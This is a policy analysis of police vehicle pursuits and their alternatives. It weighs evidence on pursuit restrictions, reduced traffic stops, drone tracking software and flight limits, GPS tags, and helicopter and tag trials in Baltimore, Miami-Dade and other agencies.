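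Washington eased its limits on police chases in 2024. The Policing Project's *Restricting vehicle pursuits* lists testimony by the group's deputy policy director against the initiative proposing the change. If car thefts then fell faster in Washington than in similar states, the case that allowing more chases deters theft would be much stronger. A before-and-after comparison within Washington alone would overstate the looser rule's effect, because car theft was already falling across the country.

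Milwaukee limited chases to violent felonies in 2010 and began loosening the rule in 2015 after a surge in car thefts. If the 2010 rule caused the surge, the effect took years to appear, or at least to alarm the city. In 2017 rising complaints about speeding and reckless driving led the city to allow chases for reckless driving and drug dealing. Pursuits rose from 369 that year to 940 in 2018, according to Pattison-Gordon's article. The number of chases that injured suspects more than tripled, as did the number that injured officers and the number that injured bystanders, which rose from 11 to 38. More than half of the chases in 2018 exceeded 75 miles an hour.

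Two explanations fit these numbers. Officers may have started chasing drivers they used to let go, in which case the rise has nothing to do with how many people fled. Or many Milwaukee drivers may have come to expect to escape, and the first year of chasing was needed to teach them otherwise. If the second explanation is right, pursuits should later have dropped well below 940 without another rule change. The city's Fire and Police Commission now wants tighter limits again, and the police chief opposes them.

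Two neighboring police forces in Virginia offer a smaller test. Roanoke County tightened its rules in December 2013, and pursuits fell from about 16 a year to 8. The city of Roanoke had its strictest rule from February 2016 to January 2017, when pursuits ran at about 42 a year, roughly half the rate under its original policy. *Measuring the Costs and Benefits Associated with Vehicle Pursuit Policies* (Gillooly, Owens and Mueller-Smith, 2021) found no change in crime relative to other Virginia departments. Arrest rates fell by about 2 percentage points, mostly for less serious offenses and drunk driving, while arrest rates for serious violent and property crimes rose.

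Police chased so rarely to begin with that a measurable change in crime would be surprising. The loss of drunk-driving arrests does matter, though, because drunk drivers kill people even when police don't chase them. The study's estimate that an average county chase under the old policy caused about $200 in expected harm deserves no weight, because at one death per 190 chases it would value a life at less than $40,000.

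Strict rules also do not stop officers from starting chases. Connecticut has generally restricted pursuits to violent crimes and emergencies since 2019, and in 2025 its police ended 80 percent of their pursuits early, according to Police1's *Conn. police terminated 80% of pursuits early due to restrictions in 2025* (2026). In Roanoke County, the average length of a pursuit fell from 5.2 minutes to 2.9. A driver whom police chase for two minutes and then stop chasing may be the best candidate for tracking, because officers wanted to catch him and the rule made them give up.

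Many officials have found the deterrence argument persuasive. Florida, Washington, DC, and San Francisco loosened their pursuit rules in 2024, although Michigan tightened its own. One Florida county allowed more pursuits in 2025 because it thought too many drivers were fleeing traffic stops. California Governor Gavin Newsom pressed Oakland to let its officers chase more, according to KFF Health News' *Law and Order or Bystander Safety?* In July 2026 Las Vegas began allowing pursuits of suspected drunk drivers and stolen cars, according to Police1's *LVMPD policy updates allow more vehicle pursuits of certain suspects* (2026). Those are the offenses for which evidence from Washington and Roanoke suggests that restricting pursuits has drawbacks.

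Hall and Nix, the dissertation and the Roanoke study measured crime, arrests or crashes, but not how many drivers flee. A department could measure this by logging every driver who refuses to stop, whether or not officers give chase, and dividing the total by the number of attempted stops. If that share stayed flat after a city announced a strict rule on chases, the deterrence argument would be much weaker.

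### Making fewer traffic stops

Most chases begin with a traffic offense, so a city could also prevent some by making fewer traffic stops. Many cities have cut back, some by policy and others because they have fewer officers. But drivers might then speed more and kill more people than the chases would have.

*Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions* (Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon, 2026) examined six cities, three with large, lasting declines in traffic stops and three with smaller or temporary changes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded largely by the motoring clubs, published the study in July 2026. The researchers fitted a time-series model to each city's monthly crash counts, accounting for seasons and long-term trends, and tested whether crashes changed after stops declined. They had planned to use comparison cities but found almost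 no large city where stops had held steady.

Among the cities with large declines in stops, fatal and serious-injury crashes rose significantly in Minneapolis and Philadelphia but not in Nashville. They also rose in Chicago and Saint Paul, where stops had changed less. Of the three cities with large declines, only Nashville had a study period that ended before the pandemic, when dangerous driving increased across much of the country. The pandemic therefore explains the pattern about as well as the decline in stops does. The researchers call the results inconsistent and do not claim that fewer stops caused the crashes.

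The reason for a stop probably matters more than the number of stops. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a reform in Fayetteville, North Carolina, where police shifted their attention to dangerous driving from 2013 through 2016. Road deaths fell 28 percent relative to a proper comparison group. However, police made more stops in total, so the reform is evidence for enforcing speed limits but provides little evidence about the effects of making fewer stops.

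More relevant evidence comes from Saint Paul and the surrounding county, where a policy steered officers away from stops over minor equipment violations, which police often use as a pretext to look for other crimes. Such stops fell from an average of 487 a month to 49, giving drivers about 440 fewer occasions to flee each month. The Justice Innovation Lab, a research group, found no significant change in crashes, road deaths or gun seizures. The AAA researchers, using their own model, found more fatal and serious crashes in Saint Paul but fewer injury crashes and fewer speed-related ones, which would be a strange combination if drivers had stopped fearing the police.

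## How does a drone, plane or tag follow a suspect, and when does it lose them?

A drone can replace a chase only if it reaches the driver before he disappears and follows the right car until officers can stop it safely. GPS tags, camera planes and plate readers avoid some of these problems but have others.

### From the call to the scene

Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first drone as first responder (DFR) program in October 2018, according to King, Major and McCollum's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023). In a typical program today, the response starts while the caller is still on the phone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to 911 calls live, decides whether a view from above would help, and asks a pilot on one of two rooftops to launch. The drone often arrives within 70 seconds, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a federally supported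 center that evaluates police technology. A drone flying at a typical speed of 42 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time. Brookhaven's drones can arrive that quickly because the city is small and the two launch sites cover only about half of it.

Other departments have replaced the rooftop pilot with a dock, a weatherproof box that charges the drone and launches it by remote command. Drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, leave their docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

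But a chase that starts at a traffic stop usually involves no 911 call, so Miami Beach police are testing drones that respond to an officer's request for backup instead. The officer's body camera broadcasts its location, and a drone automatically flies there. If the driver then pulls away, the drone may already be overhead.

### How software keeps hold of a car

Once the drone arrives, the pilot finds the suspect on the screen. Software can then keep the target in view or link successive sightings of it, which is called autonomous tracking. Skydio's *SFPD Drone tracks car burglary suspect to arrest* describes a San Francisco case in which a drone followed a burglary suspect's car without manual steering until plainclothes officers made the arrest. Skydio made the drone and chose which flight to publicize.

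Tracking software uses a detector, a neural network trained on labeled images, to draw a box around every vehicle in each frame. A second program, the tracker, connects each car's boxes from one frame to the next. It uses the car's recent position and speed to predict where the car should be in the next frame, then compares that prediction with the boxes the detector finds.

A recent example comes from Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*. Their tracker scores each possible pairing of a predicted box with a detected one, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a very poor one, and combines the scores with fixed weights:

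mismatch = 0.5 × distance + 0.4 × difference in appearance + 0.1 × lack of overlap

The tracker then chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total. To compare appearance, it condenses the pixels inside each box into 64 numbers. It is trained so that pictures of the same car produce similar numbers and pictures of different cars produce different ones.

Appearance is a weak clue from the air because a car may fill only a few dozen pixels. When Chou and colleagues matched on appearance alone, their tracker confused one car with another 224 times across 20 test videos. Adding the distance score cut that to 174, and using the full formula cut it to 172. The researchers chose the weights on the same videos they tested on, so the final figure is slightly better than it should be. The drone's own motion also makes matching harder, because the whole scene shifts whenever the aircraft turns. *Tracking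 the Unstable* (2025) addresses this problem.

When a car drives under an overpass, the detector can't see it. The tracker keeps predicting the car's position and checks for a new detection there, but Chou and colleagues' version drops the car after 30 missed frames, about one second of ordinary video. At 30 mph a car travels 44 feet in that time, roughly the width of a two-lane road but much less than the width of a highway. In their tests, the tracker kept following cars that passed behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and the roof of a toll station, but it treated a car that disappeared for 50 frames as a new vehicle. They also ran six trackers on two clips of cars passing under a bridge. In one clip, three of the six gave new identities to all three cars.

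Waiting longer for a hidden car to reappear would not necessarily solve the problem, because its position becomes less certain with time. If the car may have sped up or slowed down by 10 mph, its position is uncertain by about 15 feet either way after one second and by about 150 feet after ten, when several cars could be close enough to be the right one. Prediction is useless in a parking garage or a tunnel with more than one exit, where the driver can also stop, turn around or leave on foot. Crowds cause a similar problem, because people overlap in the picture and change direction without warning.

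An operator notices when the software loses a car but may not notice when it switches to a similar one nearby, and officers may then stop a stranger at gunpoint. Chou and colleagues set their tracker to miss a match rather than risk a wrong one, which is also the right choice for police.

These tests are harder than police work in one respect. Trackers in the study follow every vehicle in view, while a police pilot needs to follow only one car and can correct the software. Even the best tracker scored about 38 out of 100 for keeping identities consistent. When a suspect goes out of the drone's sight, police can sometimes still catch him because they know where he went. In Macomb County, Michigan, a drone followed a teenager on an electric bike through several neighborhoods and into a parking garage, where deputies arrested him, according to Hoodline (2026).

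### Handing the target to another drone

The Skydio X10, a common police drone, flies for up to 40 minutes. If the suspect is still moving after that, another drone has to take over and identify the same car. This can be hard because the two drones see the street from different angles, and ordinary GPS positions are too imprecise to tell one car from the car beside it.

A research system by Kim, James and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, uses geometry to hand a target from one drone to another. The departing drone carries a printed marker, which the arriving drone uses to work out their relative positions. The departing drone measures the target's position in three dimensions and transmits it, and the arriving drone looks for the target there in its own picture. The arriving drone draws a box around the target and sends it back, and the departing drone hands over only if that box overlaps well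 with its own for several frames in a row. In outdoor tests with lookalike targets, the arriving drone identified the right one in 96 percent of frames.

*HARP* (2026), from the same group, covers the case where the arriving drone can't see the target at all. The software works out whether the camera is pointing the wrong way or something is blocking the view, since a drone can fix the first by turning but the second only by moving. It found the target in all 49 standard simulations and 15 of 16 harder ones. These methods need the two drones to fly close together. When there is a gap in camera coverage, software can instead match vehicles by direction of travel, lane and timing, as in *A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking* (2026). This works on a highway, where a car has few exits, but much less well on a street grid.

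Police products handle the handover more simply. A pilot whose drone is low on battery can summon a second one, which flies itself to the scene while the first stays there, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. The pilot can then check by eye that both cameras show the same car.

The pilot guides officers to the suspect by radioing streets and directions, and many departments also stream the video to patrol cars. Officers on the ground need to be close enough to act when the driver stops but far enough back that the driver doesn't see them.

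### What pilots do and what software does

According to King and colleagues, a typical program in 2023 needed an operator indoors to fly the drone, a licensed pilot on the roof to take over in an emergency, and observers watching the sky for other aircraft. Software has since taken over much of the flying, but many departments don't use it.

| Task | Usual practice | Automated in some programs or products |
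|---|---|---|
| Choosing the call | A person listens to 911 | A gunshot sensor or software triggers the launch |
| Flying there | A pilot steers, or enters an address | The drone plans its route and avoids obstacles |
| Choosing whom to follow | A person | Still a person |
| Keeping the target in view | A pilot steers the camera | Software follows the selected target |
| Returning to base | A pilot or the drone | The drone flies back, lands and recharges |
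| Sending officers in | A person | Still a person |

The most automated product in CJTTEC's guide comes from Aerodome, now part of Flock Safety. Its software can determine whether a 911 call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one. Miami Beach's drone program is closer to ordinary practice. Most of its flights are still manual, and at least two people staff its single launch site, one to fly and one to talk to officers.

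The newest step is letting one pilot supervise several drones. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) standard police waiver limits each pilot to one drone, but the agency reviews exceptions case by case and typically allows up to about four, officials said at a conference covered in Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Las Vegas police got approval in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). A private security firm has permission for one pilot to fly six, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*.

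Skydio expects a pilot running four drones to supervise while software does the flying. Charlton's *Multi-Drone Operations*, written for the company, describes this arrangement when one drone relieves another or a second call comes in nearby. By February 2026, the company's drones had automatically avoided each other more than 4,500 times in live operations, with no reported failures. That is good evidence about collisions, but it doesn't show whether the camera is still on the right car. A pilot watching four screens will catch fewer of the moments when software switches to the wrong car under a bridge than a pilot watching one, so correct identification depends more on the software.

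### Can a drone keep up with a car?

The LAPD's drones fly at up to 42 mph, according to Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*. If a driver flees at 90 mph just as a drone takes off from a dock two miles away, the drone needs just under three minutes to reach the scene. By then the car is more than four miles further on and pulling away by 0.8 miles every minute.

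Few drivers can hold 90 mph across a city. In the table, the drone again takes off from two miles away as the car leaves. The car drives directly away from the dock, which is the worst case for the police.

| Car's average speed | Drone at 42 mph | Drone at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Catches up after 5.5 minutes, 3.8 miles from the dock | 3 minutes, 3 miles |
| 30 mph | 10 minutes, 7 miles | 4 minutes, 4 miles |
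| 45 mph | Never | 8 minutes, 8 miles |
| 90 mph | Never | Never |

Traffic therefore matters more than the drone's top speed. An ordinary police drone does well against a driver stuck at 20 mph. If the driver is going 30 mph, the drone catches up only after seven miles, and in Warren, Michigan, drones can go no more than six miles from base, according to WXYZ. Even a 60-mph drone does not catch a car on an open highway. Street layout helps the drone a little, because it can fly straight while the car has to follow the roads. A driver zigzagging diagonally across a square grid has to average 59 mph to get away from a 42-mph drone. Wind can help or hurt the drone, and a 20-mph headwind roughly halves its ground speed.

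A drone that starts directly above the car is much less likely to lose it, because the camera can still follow the car after it outruns the drone. Skydio's X10 can follow a vehicle from three miles away, according to The Droning Company's *Skydio X10 Helps Law Officers Track Suspects in the Dark* (2023). A car at 90 mph would take almost four minutes to get that far ahead of a drone flying at 42 mph. But three miles is realistic only over open ground. From 200 feet up, a common height limit for police drones, a 20-foot house three miles away hides the third of a mile of ground behind it.

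A drone can also wait for a car that is coming toward it. In July 2026, sheriff's deputies chased a pickup toward Spokane, Washington, until the chase became too dangerous to continue. City police put a drone above the truck while patrol cars stayed out of the way. The driver slowed down and police arrested a suspect, according to DroneXL (2026). If drivers generally slow down once nobody seems to be following, the top rows of the table apply and current drones are fast enough; otherwise, the bottom rows apply.

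A city can shorten its drones' flights by adding docks, but the cost rises quickly. If docks stand in a square grid and no point is more than two miles from one, each dock covers eight square miles, so a city of 100 square miles needs about 13. Halving the longest flight to one mile takes four times as many, about 50. Because most chases end within three minutes, a drone in a 13-dock city would often arrive just as the chase ended.

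Longer flight time helps only after the drone has found the car. With a 40-minute battery and a three-minute trip each way, a drone can watch a parked car for at most 34 minutes. If recharging took as long as flying, watching it continuously would take three drones. Police in Redmond, Washington, complained to CJTTEC that they can't quickly swap the batteries of drones in docks. BRINC's new Guardian drone is supposed to fly for more than 60 minutes at more than 60 mph. It uses satellite internet because police drones often depend on phone networks that can drop out during a long flight, as McNabb reported. *One Operator, Multiple Drones* (McNabb, 2025) reports that Skydio has announced a long-range fixed-wing drone. Fixed-wing aircraft generally fly further than multirotors on the same battery, but they can't hover over a parked car.

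Helicopters can already outrun cars and stay up for hours, and King and colleagues consider them well suited to long-distance pursuit. But they are so expensive that many departments have none, and where one exists, it may be half an hour away. Helicopters can also lose a suspect under an overpass or in a garage.

### GPS tags

A GPS tag is an adhesive dart containing a GPS receiver and a cellular transmitter, which sends the car's position to a map that dispatchers and officers can see. Once the dart has stuck, the officer can drop back, because tracking the car no longer requires matching its speed or keeping it in sight.

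To tag a car, an officer must first get within a few car lengths and roughly in line with it, so tagging a fleeing driver usually begins as a pursuit. Darts can miss, bounce off or fail to stick to a wet or dirty surface, and motorcycles are small targets. A driver who hears the impact can pull over and remove the tag. Concrete blocks satellite signals, so the map stops updating when the car enters a garage or tunnel, though it usually resumes when the car comes out. The officer knows exactly which car was tagged, whereas software following a car from the air can confuse it with a similar one. But the tag tracks only the car, so if the driver parks and walks away before officers arrive, they may find the car without the suspect.

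### Camera planes and plate readers

Drones and tags are useful only if police act while the suspect is fleeing. Persistent aerial surveillance, which means filming from a camera plane, lets police start tracking later. The plane carries several cameras, and software combines their pictures into a single image about once a second. If someone is shot at noon, an analyst can go back to the noon images, find the dots that show people and vehicles near the scene, and follow them backward to where they came from and forward to where they went.

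Covering so much ground leaves little detail. If 200 million pixels cover 30 square miles, each pixel shows a patch about two feet across. A person is a dot, and a car is a short smudge with no readable plate. The slow frame rate also makes cars hard to follow. In ordinary video, a car barely moves between frames, so the boxes that software draws around it overlap from one frame to the next. At one frame a second, a car going 30 mph jumps 44 feet, about three car lengths, and may land close to where another car just was. Without overlap or a distinct appearance, software easily confuses one car with another. Analysts in programs such as Baltimore's therefore followed each dot by hand, using lanes, turns and common sense, a job that better software is now making cheaper. Trees, tall buildings, clouds and darkness break the track, and so do crowds, where dots merge.

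Analysts also can't identify a dot from the aerial images alone. They need a camera on the ground that the dot passed, and a license plate reader is especially useful. If the dot passed a reader at 12:04 and the reader logged only one car then, police can match the dot to that car's plate number and look up the registered owner.

Plate readers help drones find lost cars in the same way. A pilot who reads the plate before losing the car can search for it, and the next reader the car passes shows where to send a drone. The Droning Company reported that the X10's camera can read a plate from 800 feet away, so a drone that can't keep up may need only a few seconds of clear view. BRINC's control software can already show plate-reader data beside the drone's video, and EFF has described drones that carry plate readers themselves.

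Plate readers don't cover every road, so police can lose a car that leaves the network. Readers also can't help with stolen or fake plates, or with the electric motorcycles that teenagers ride without plates. Because a reader identifies the car rather than the driver, the track may lead to the home of someone who had lent the car out.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Under the FAA's ordinary rules, a drone pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone, which limits flights to about 1 to 1.5 miles from the launch site, according to CJTTEC. Police need a waiver to fly a drone from a desk. Since the spring of 2025, the FAA has approved most police applications within a week, down from several months.

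The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) sets the terms for public safety drone flights. About 87 percent of applicants use a version that generally keeps drones at or below 200 feet, or within 100 feet of the top of a nearby obstacle, where other aircraft rarely fly. The rest have radar or similar equipment to detect other aircraft and may fly up to 400 feet. Both versions were still in force in September 2026, according to Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026).

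A drone can see more of the ground behind buildings when it flies higher. At 200 feet, a drone 1,000 feet from a 40-foot building has a blind spot 250 feet long behind the building. At 400 feet, the blind spot shrinks to about 110 feet. The drone can also circle to look behind the building, an approach that *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Tracking by a Dubins Vehicle using Visibility Volumes* (2025) develops mathematically, but a slow drone may not have time to do this.

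The waiver sets no maximum distance, but it requires three miles of visibility and 500 feet of clearance below any cloud, so a drone cannot fly at 200 feet when the cloud base is under 700 feet. Every drone must also fly with a flashing anti-collision light, day and night. The Spokane police said the people in the pickup did not know a drone was above them, which is believable for a driver watching the road, but the FAA does not let police deliberately fly a drone unlit.

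A permanent rule, Part 108, is close and would create a standard framework for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026, but by December 3 the FAA had not issued the final rule, which a White House office had been reviewing since July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule's contents were not public when the review began (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

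The proposed rule would make some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. Drones would still have to yield near airports and heliports, in the busiest airspace and over the most densely populated areas, such as a big city's downtown. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January 2026, and a Government Accountability Office report later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would avoid each other. Until the rule takes effect, police departments will keep flying under their four-year waivers.

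## Do chases end more safely when police follow from the air or by tag?

Tracking a fleeing car by drone, helicopter or GPS tag makes the road safer only if the driver slows down. Supporters expect that once the patrol car drops back and turns off its lights and siren, the driver will stop feeling chased and return to a normal speed, and officers can move in after the car has parked. But the driver may keep speeding, the police may lose the car, or the arrest may go badly.

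### Do drivers slow down when police drop back?

In the 1990s, researchers interviewed 146 people in jails in Omaha, Miami and Columbia, South Carolina, who had fled from police by car. *Police Pursuit* (Alpert, 1997) reported that more than 70 percent said they would have slowed down once they "felt safe." Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, has worked on most of the studies in this area. For the drivers, feeling safe meant getting about two blocks from police on city streets or about two and a half miles on a freeway, which takes at least 100 seconds at 90 mph. *Evidence-Based Decisions on Police Pursuits* (Schultz, Hudak and Alpert, 2010) reported that officers guessed a similar distance for city streets but almost four miles for a freeway. The Police Executive Research Forum's figure of 75 percent probably comes from the same interviews, so it is not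 separate evidence.

These answers describe what people in jail thought they would do. In the same interviews, 53 percent said they were willing to run "at all costs," and 64 percent had believed they would not be caught.

GPS tags provide better evidence, because they record the car's speed after the police drop back. StarChase, the company that makes the tags, reported the results of a trial funded by the Justice Department. According to *Pursuit Management* (Fischbach, Hadsdy and McCall, 2013), tagged drivers slowed to within 10 mph of the speed limit in under two minutes on average. Alpert's appendix to the company's report describes the 36 cases individually, and they look less reassuring.

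Thirteen of the 36 drivers never exceeded the speed limit. Another 18 sped and have a recorded time for slowing down, which averaged a little over three minutes, with a median of about two. Counting the 13 who never sped as zeros brings the average below two minutes, which is probably how the company got its figure. Four drivers took six minutes or more, long enough to travel at least eight miles at 80 mph, and one, who reached more than 90 mph in a stolen car, took 15.

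Most drivers seem to slow down, but a minority keep speeding for miles with nobody behind them. The shoplifter who killed two teenagers after a brief chase and the British driver who ended up in a ditch may have been among them. An officer who drops back can't tell whether the driver will slow down. Tracking the car still helps, because police can clear the road in front of it.

### Helicopters in Baltimore and Miami-Dade

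The only detailed counts of how chases end when police track the car come from two helicopter units. For *Helicopters and Their Use in Police Pursuit*, Alpert and MacDonald (1997) flew with crews in Baltimore and in Miami-Dade County, Florida, and reviewed their flight logs. Baltimore discouraged car chases, and Miami-Dade allowed them only for violent felonies. When a driver fled and no helicopter was available, patrol officers usually gave up. When a helicopter was overhead, they turned off their sirens, slowed down, and stayed in the area while the crew radioed directions.

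In Baltimore, helicopters joined 89 pursuits from July 1995 through June 1996, and police made arrests in 74 of them, or 83 percent. In Miami-Dade, police made arrests in 39 of 43 helicopter pursuits in 1996, or 91 percent, and in 152 of 163 from 1994 through 1996, or 93 percent.

*Helicopters in Pursuit Operations* (Alpert, 1998), a published summary of the study, compared these rates with about 75 percent for chases by car. Baltimore had only 89 pursuits, so its true rate could be anywhere from 75 to 91 percent, and its advantage may be due to chance. The gap in Miami-Dade is too large for chance to explain. The county's officers had made arrests in 75 percent of more than 1,000 ground pursuits in the early 1990s. But the arrest rate for ground pursuits varies a lot between departments, and in Omaha it was only 52 percent.

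The safety figures are more mixed. Of the 163 helicopter pursuits in Miami-Dade, 45 (28 percent) involved an accident, and the share barely changed from year to year. Alpert and MacDonald report that none of the accidents caused a serious injury, while 41 percent of the county's ground pursuits led to a personal injury. The difference favors helicopters, but a crash in more than a quarter of cases is a poor result for a method meant to calm drivers down. Alpert's summary left out the accident count, and Baltimore's logs did not include one.

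The Miami-Dade logs also don't show when the accidents happened. A driver may have crashed before the helicopter arrived, or because patrol cars stayed close behind. Alpert and MacDonald thought patrol cars that stayed involved made high speeds and accidents more likely, but they gave no figures. Some of the accidents may have been minor. In one case, two people jumped out of a suspected stolen car and let it roll into a parked one. The researchers tried to match the flight logs with patrol officers' pursuit records, which might have settled this, but could not link the two.

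Even on this evidence, helicopters are attractive because they can add an observer to a chase without putting another police car on the road. In Miami-Dade's ground pursuits, fewer suspects escaped when more police cars joined in, but more people got hurt.

### Which chases does a helicopter join?

Because most chases end within three minutes, a helicopter joins only the ones that last until it arrives. This can make helicopters look more effective than they are.

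A police helicopter can have a high arrest rate without helping to catch anyone, because many drivers who escape do so before it arrives. Suppose police chase 100 drivers by car and 25 escape. Half of the chases end before a helicopter can get there, and 20 of the escapes happen in that half, when drivers quickly get out of sight. Of the 50 chases still going when the helicopter arrives, 45 would end in an arrest even if the crew only watched. That is a 90 percent arrest rate, about what Miami-Dade reported.

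Early crashes are left out of the helicopter's record in the same way, so its accident rate looks better than it should. But about 85 percent of Miami-Dade's helicopter pursuits involved felonies, and felony chases are the most likely to end in a crash. This makes the helicopter's rate look worse. Without the ground records, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

Chases by car may be the wrong comparison for helicopter pursuits. After Miami-Dade limited chases to violent felonies in 1992, the number fell from 279 to 51 the following year. But at least 27 of the 43 helicopter pursuits in 1996 began with a stolen car, a traffic offense or another nonviolent crime. Under the county's rule, patrol officers should have let those drivers go, so the helicopter added an arrest without preventing a chase. To judge whether it made anyone safer, researchers would have to compare those drivers with drivers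 whom officers let go, and the study has no data on how often the second group crashed.

### GPS tags

The 36 tag cases in StarChase's report involved no injuries, deaths or property damage, apart from a set of tires that officers punctured on purpose. At the federal database's 15 percent collision rate, 36 ordinary chases would produce about five crashes. Even if only the 18 cases with a recorded slowing time count as real chases, the chance of no crashes at that rate would be about one in 20.

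But Alpert describes these 36 cases as "successful applications," so a case in which the tag fell off and the driver then crashed wouldn't be on the list. StarChase also estimated that it heard about only 60 percent of the device's uses. The project originally included a control group, but StarChase and the government's program manager dropped it because they thought national pursuit statistics made it unnecessary. Those statistics can't replace a control group, since they don't show what would have happened to these particular drivers without a tag.

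Police in Austin, Texas, gave Alpert a fuller count. They fired tags 25 times in 13 months and succeeded 55 percent of the time, meaning the tag stuck and police made an arrest. Attaching the tag is risky. Officers in Arizona told Alpert they had to get within 20 feet of the other car, sometimes at 80 to 100 mph, and that not all of their colleagues would want to.

Independent researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory later obtained records from three unnamed police agencies. They had no data on chases without tags, so they compared pursuits in which the tag worked with pursuits in which it missed, fell off or sent no signal (Gaither, Gabriele and colleagues, 2017, *Pursuit Technology Impact Assessment*).

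| Agency | Pursuits with a tag fired | Tag worked | Arrests when it worked | Arrests when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of about 1 million | 46 | 28 (61%) | 27 of 28 (96%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| State police agency, mostly rural | 35 | 23 (66%) | 18 of 23 (78%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| City of about 250,000 | 92 | 41 (45%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 15 of 51 (29%) |

Across the three agencies, the tag worked in 92 of 173 pursuits, or 53 percent. At two of the agencies, police were more than twice as likely to make an arrest when it worked. The samples are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in arrest rates is 12 to 64 percentage points at the state agency and 12 to 49 at the smaller city, after correcting what looks like a swap of two intervals in the researchers' table.

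The tag made no difference to arrests in the larger city, where officers caught everyone. This may be because they could keep chasing after a tag failed. The smaller city banned chases except for violent felonies, so a failed tag often meant losing the driver. Tags seem to add the most arrests where police would otherwise have to let people go. The state agency fits this explanation less well, because its officers could also continue a chase.

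Chases in which the tag failed are an imperfect comparison group. Tags may fail more often in rain or at very high speed, when the driver is harder to catch for other reasons. A failed tag can also help the police. An Austin officer showed Alpert videos of startled drivers who pulled over when they heard a tag hit the car, even though it didn't stick.

The larger problem is that Gaither and colleagues compared arrests and recovered vehicles but not crashes or injuries, so their comparison can't show whether tagging is safer than chasing. In the larger city, for example, tags might have prevented several crashes without changing the number of arrests.

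Drivers may also adapt. One of the agencies publicized its tags in a large media campaign and later regretted it, because many suspects had learned to remove or defeat them. A driver who knows about the tags also has less reason to relax when the police drop out of sight.

The most promising use of the tags may be before a chase starts. Major Larry Scarber of the Arizona Department of Public Safety told Alpert that officers who spotted a stolen car sometimes held off on stopping it and called for a patrol car with a tag launcher. A driver who never sees flashing lights has no reason to flee. Scarber knew of several such cases, but nobody had counted them.

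### What happens when the car stops

Following a car from the air often ends in a foot chase. In Miami-Dade, suspects got out and ran in 119 of the 163 helicopter pursuits, or 73 percent. That is much safer for other motorists, but it again exposes officers to the danger of running after somebody in the dark.

Alpert and MacDonald described seven cases to show how useful the helicopters were. In one, a man suspected of killing two people was hiding in bushes in a dark park, and the crew found him with a heat-sensing camera. When the searchlight hit him, he ran toward the officers, firing a gun, and an officer shot him dead. In another, a suspect fleeing on foot ran in front of a police car, which hit him. In a third, the crew saw a robbery suspect reach back into his car for a handgun and then spotted where he dumped it. This may well have spared the officers a dangerous surprise.

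Tracking may also make the arrest itself safer. *High-Speed Pursuit* (Dunham, Alpert and colleagues, 1998) reports that about 57 percent of the drivers in the jail interviews whom police had caught said officers beat them at the end of the chase. These are the suspects' own accounts, and some may be false or exaggerated. Still, an officer who has followed calmly for ten minutes may be less likely to hit someone than one who has just driven at 100 mph. None of the helicopter or tag evaluations measured how often officers used force, so this potentially important benefit remains a guess.

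Tags and aircraft differ most at this stage. In the smaller city in the table, police recovered 38 cars in the 41 cases where the tag worked but made arrests in only 25, so at least 13 times they recovered a car without arresting anyone. A helicopter crew or drone pilot can keep watching the driver after he gets out.

### The missing comparison

The drone flights in Palm Springs, Spokane and Macomb County all ended with an arrest, but like StarChase's 36 cases, they are successes that police or drone companies had a reason to publicize. Miami-Dade's helicopter arrest figures look just as good on their own, but 28 percent of the pursuits involved an accident.

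The helicopter results also don't apply directly to drones. A drone is quieter and harder to notice, which should help drivers relax, and one that launches from a nearby dock can join a chase sooner. But most police drones can't keep up with a car on an open highway the way a helicopter can.

A fair test would include every driver who flees, whether or not officers chase, and would group them by whether a drone was available when they fled. Availability often depends on factors unrelated to the driver, such as whether the nearest drone is recharging. Grouping drivers by whether the drone reached the car would repeat the helicopter problem, because the quickest crashes and escapes would be left out of the drone group. If crashes fell from 25 percent of cases to 15 percent, a study would need about 250 drivers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. A large city with frequent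 chases could collect that many within a year or two.

Police departments would also have to change what they record. In Baltimore and Miami-Dade, patrol officers' pursuit reports omitted many drivers whom a helicopter followed, because officers who had dropped back did not have to file a report. A department that adopts tracking could therefore report far fewer pursuits even if just as many drivers fled and just as many crashed.

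## Do drones sent ahead of officers lead to fewer confrontations?

Police in Palm Springs send most of their drones to reports of trespassers, disturbances and crashes, not after fleeing drivers. On calls like these, the danger comes when officers arrive and find somebody who is frightened, drunk or armed. A drone that gets there first could reduce that danger. Its operator may see that no officer needs to go. If officers do go, they may know better what to expect, and they may be able to stay back and watch until it is safer to approach.

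### The Montgomery County trial

The most careful study so far comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, outside Washington, where police began flying drones from rooftops in late 2023. As in Brookhaven, staff listening to 911 calls can launch a drone before a dispatcher has assigned an officer. Officers can also request drones. According to the Montgomery County Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*, the department doesn't send drones to crimes that are already over and promises not to use them for patrols.

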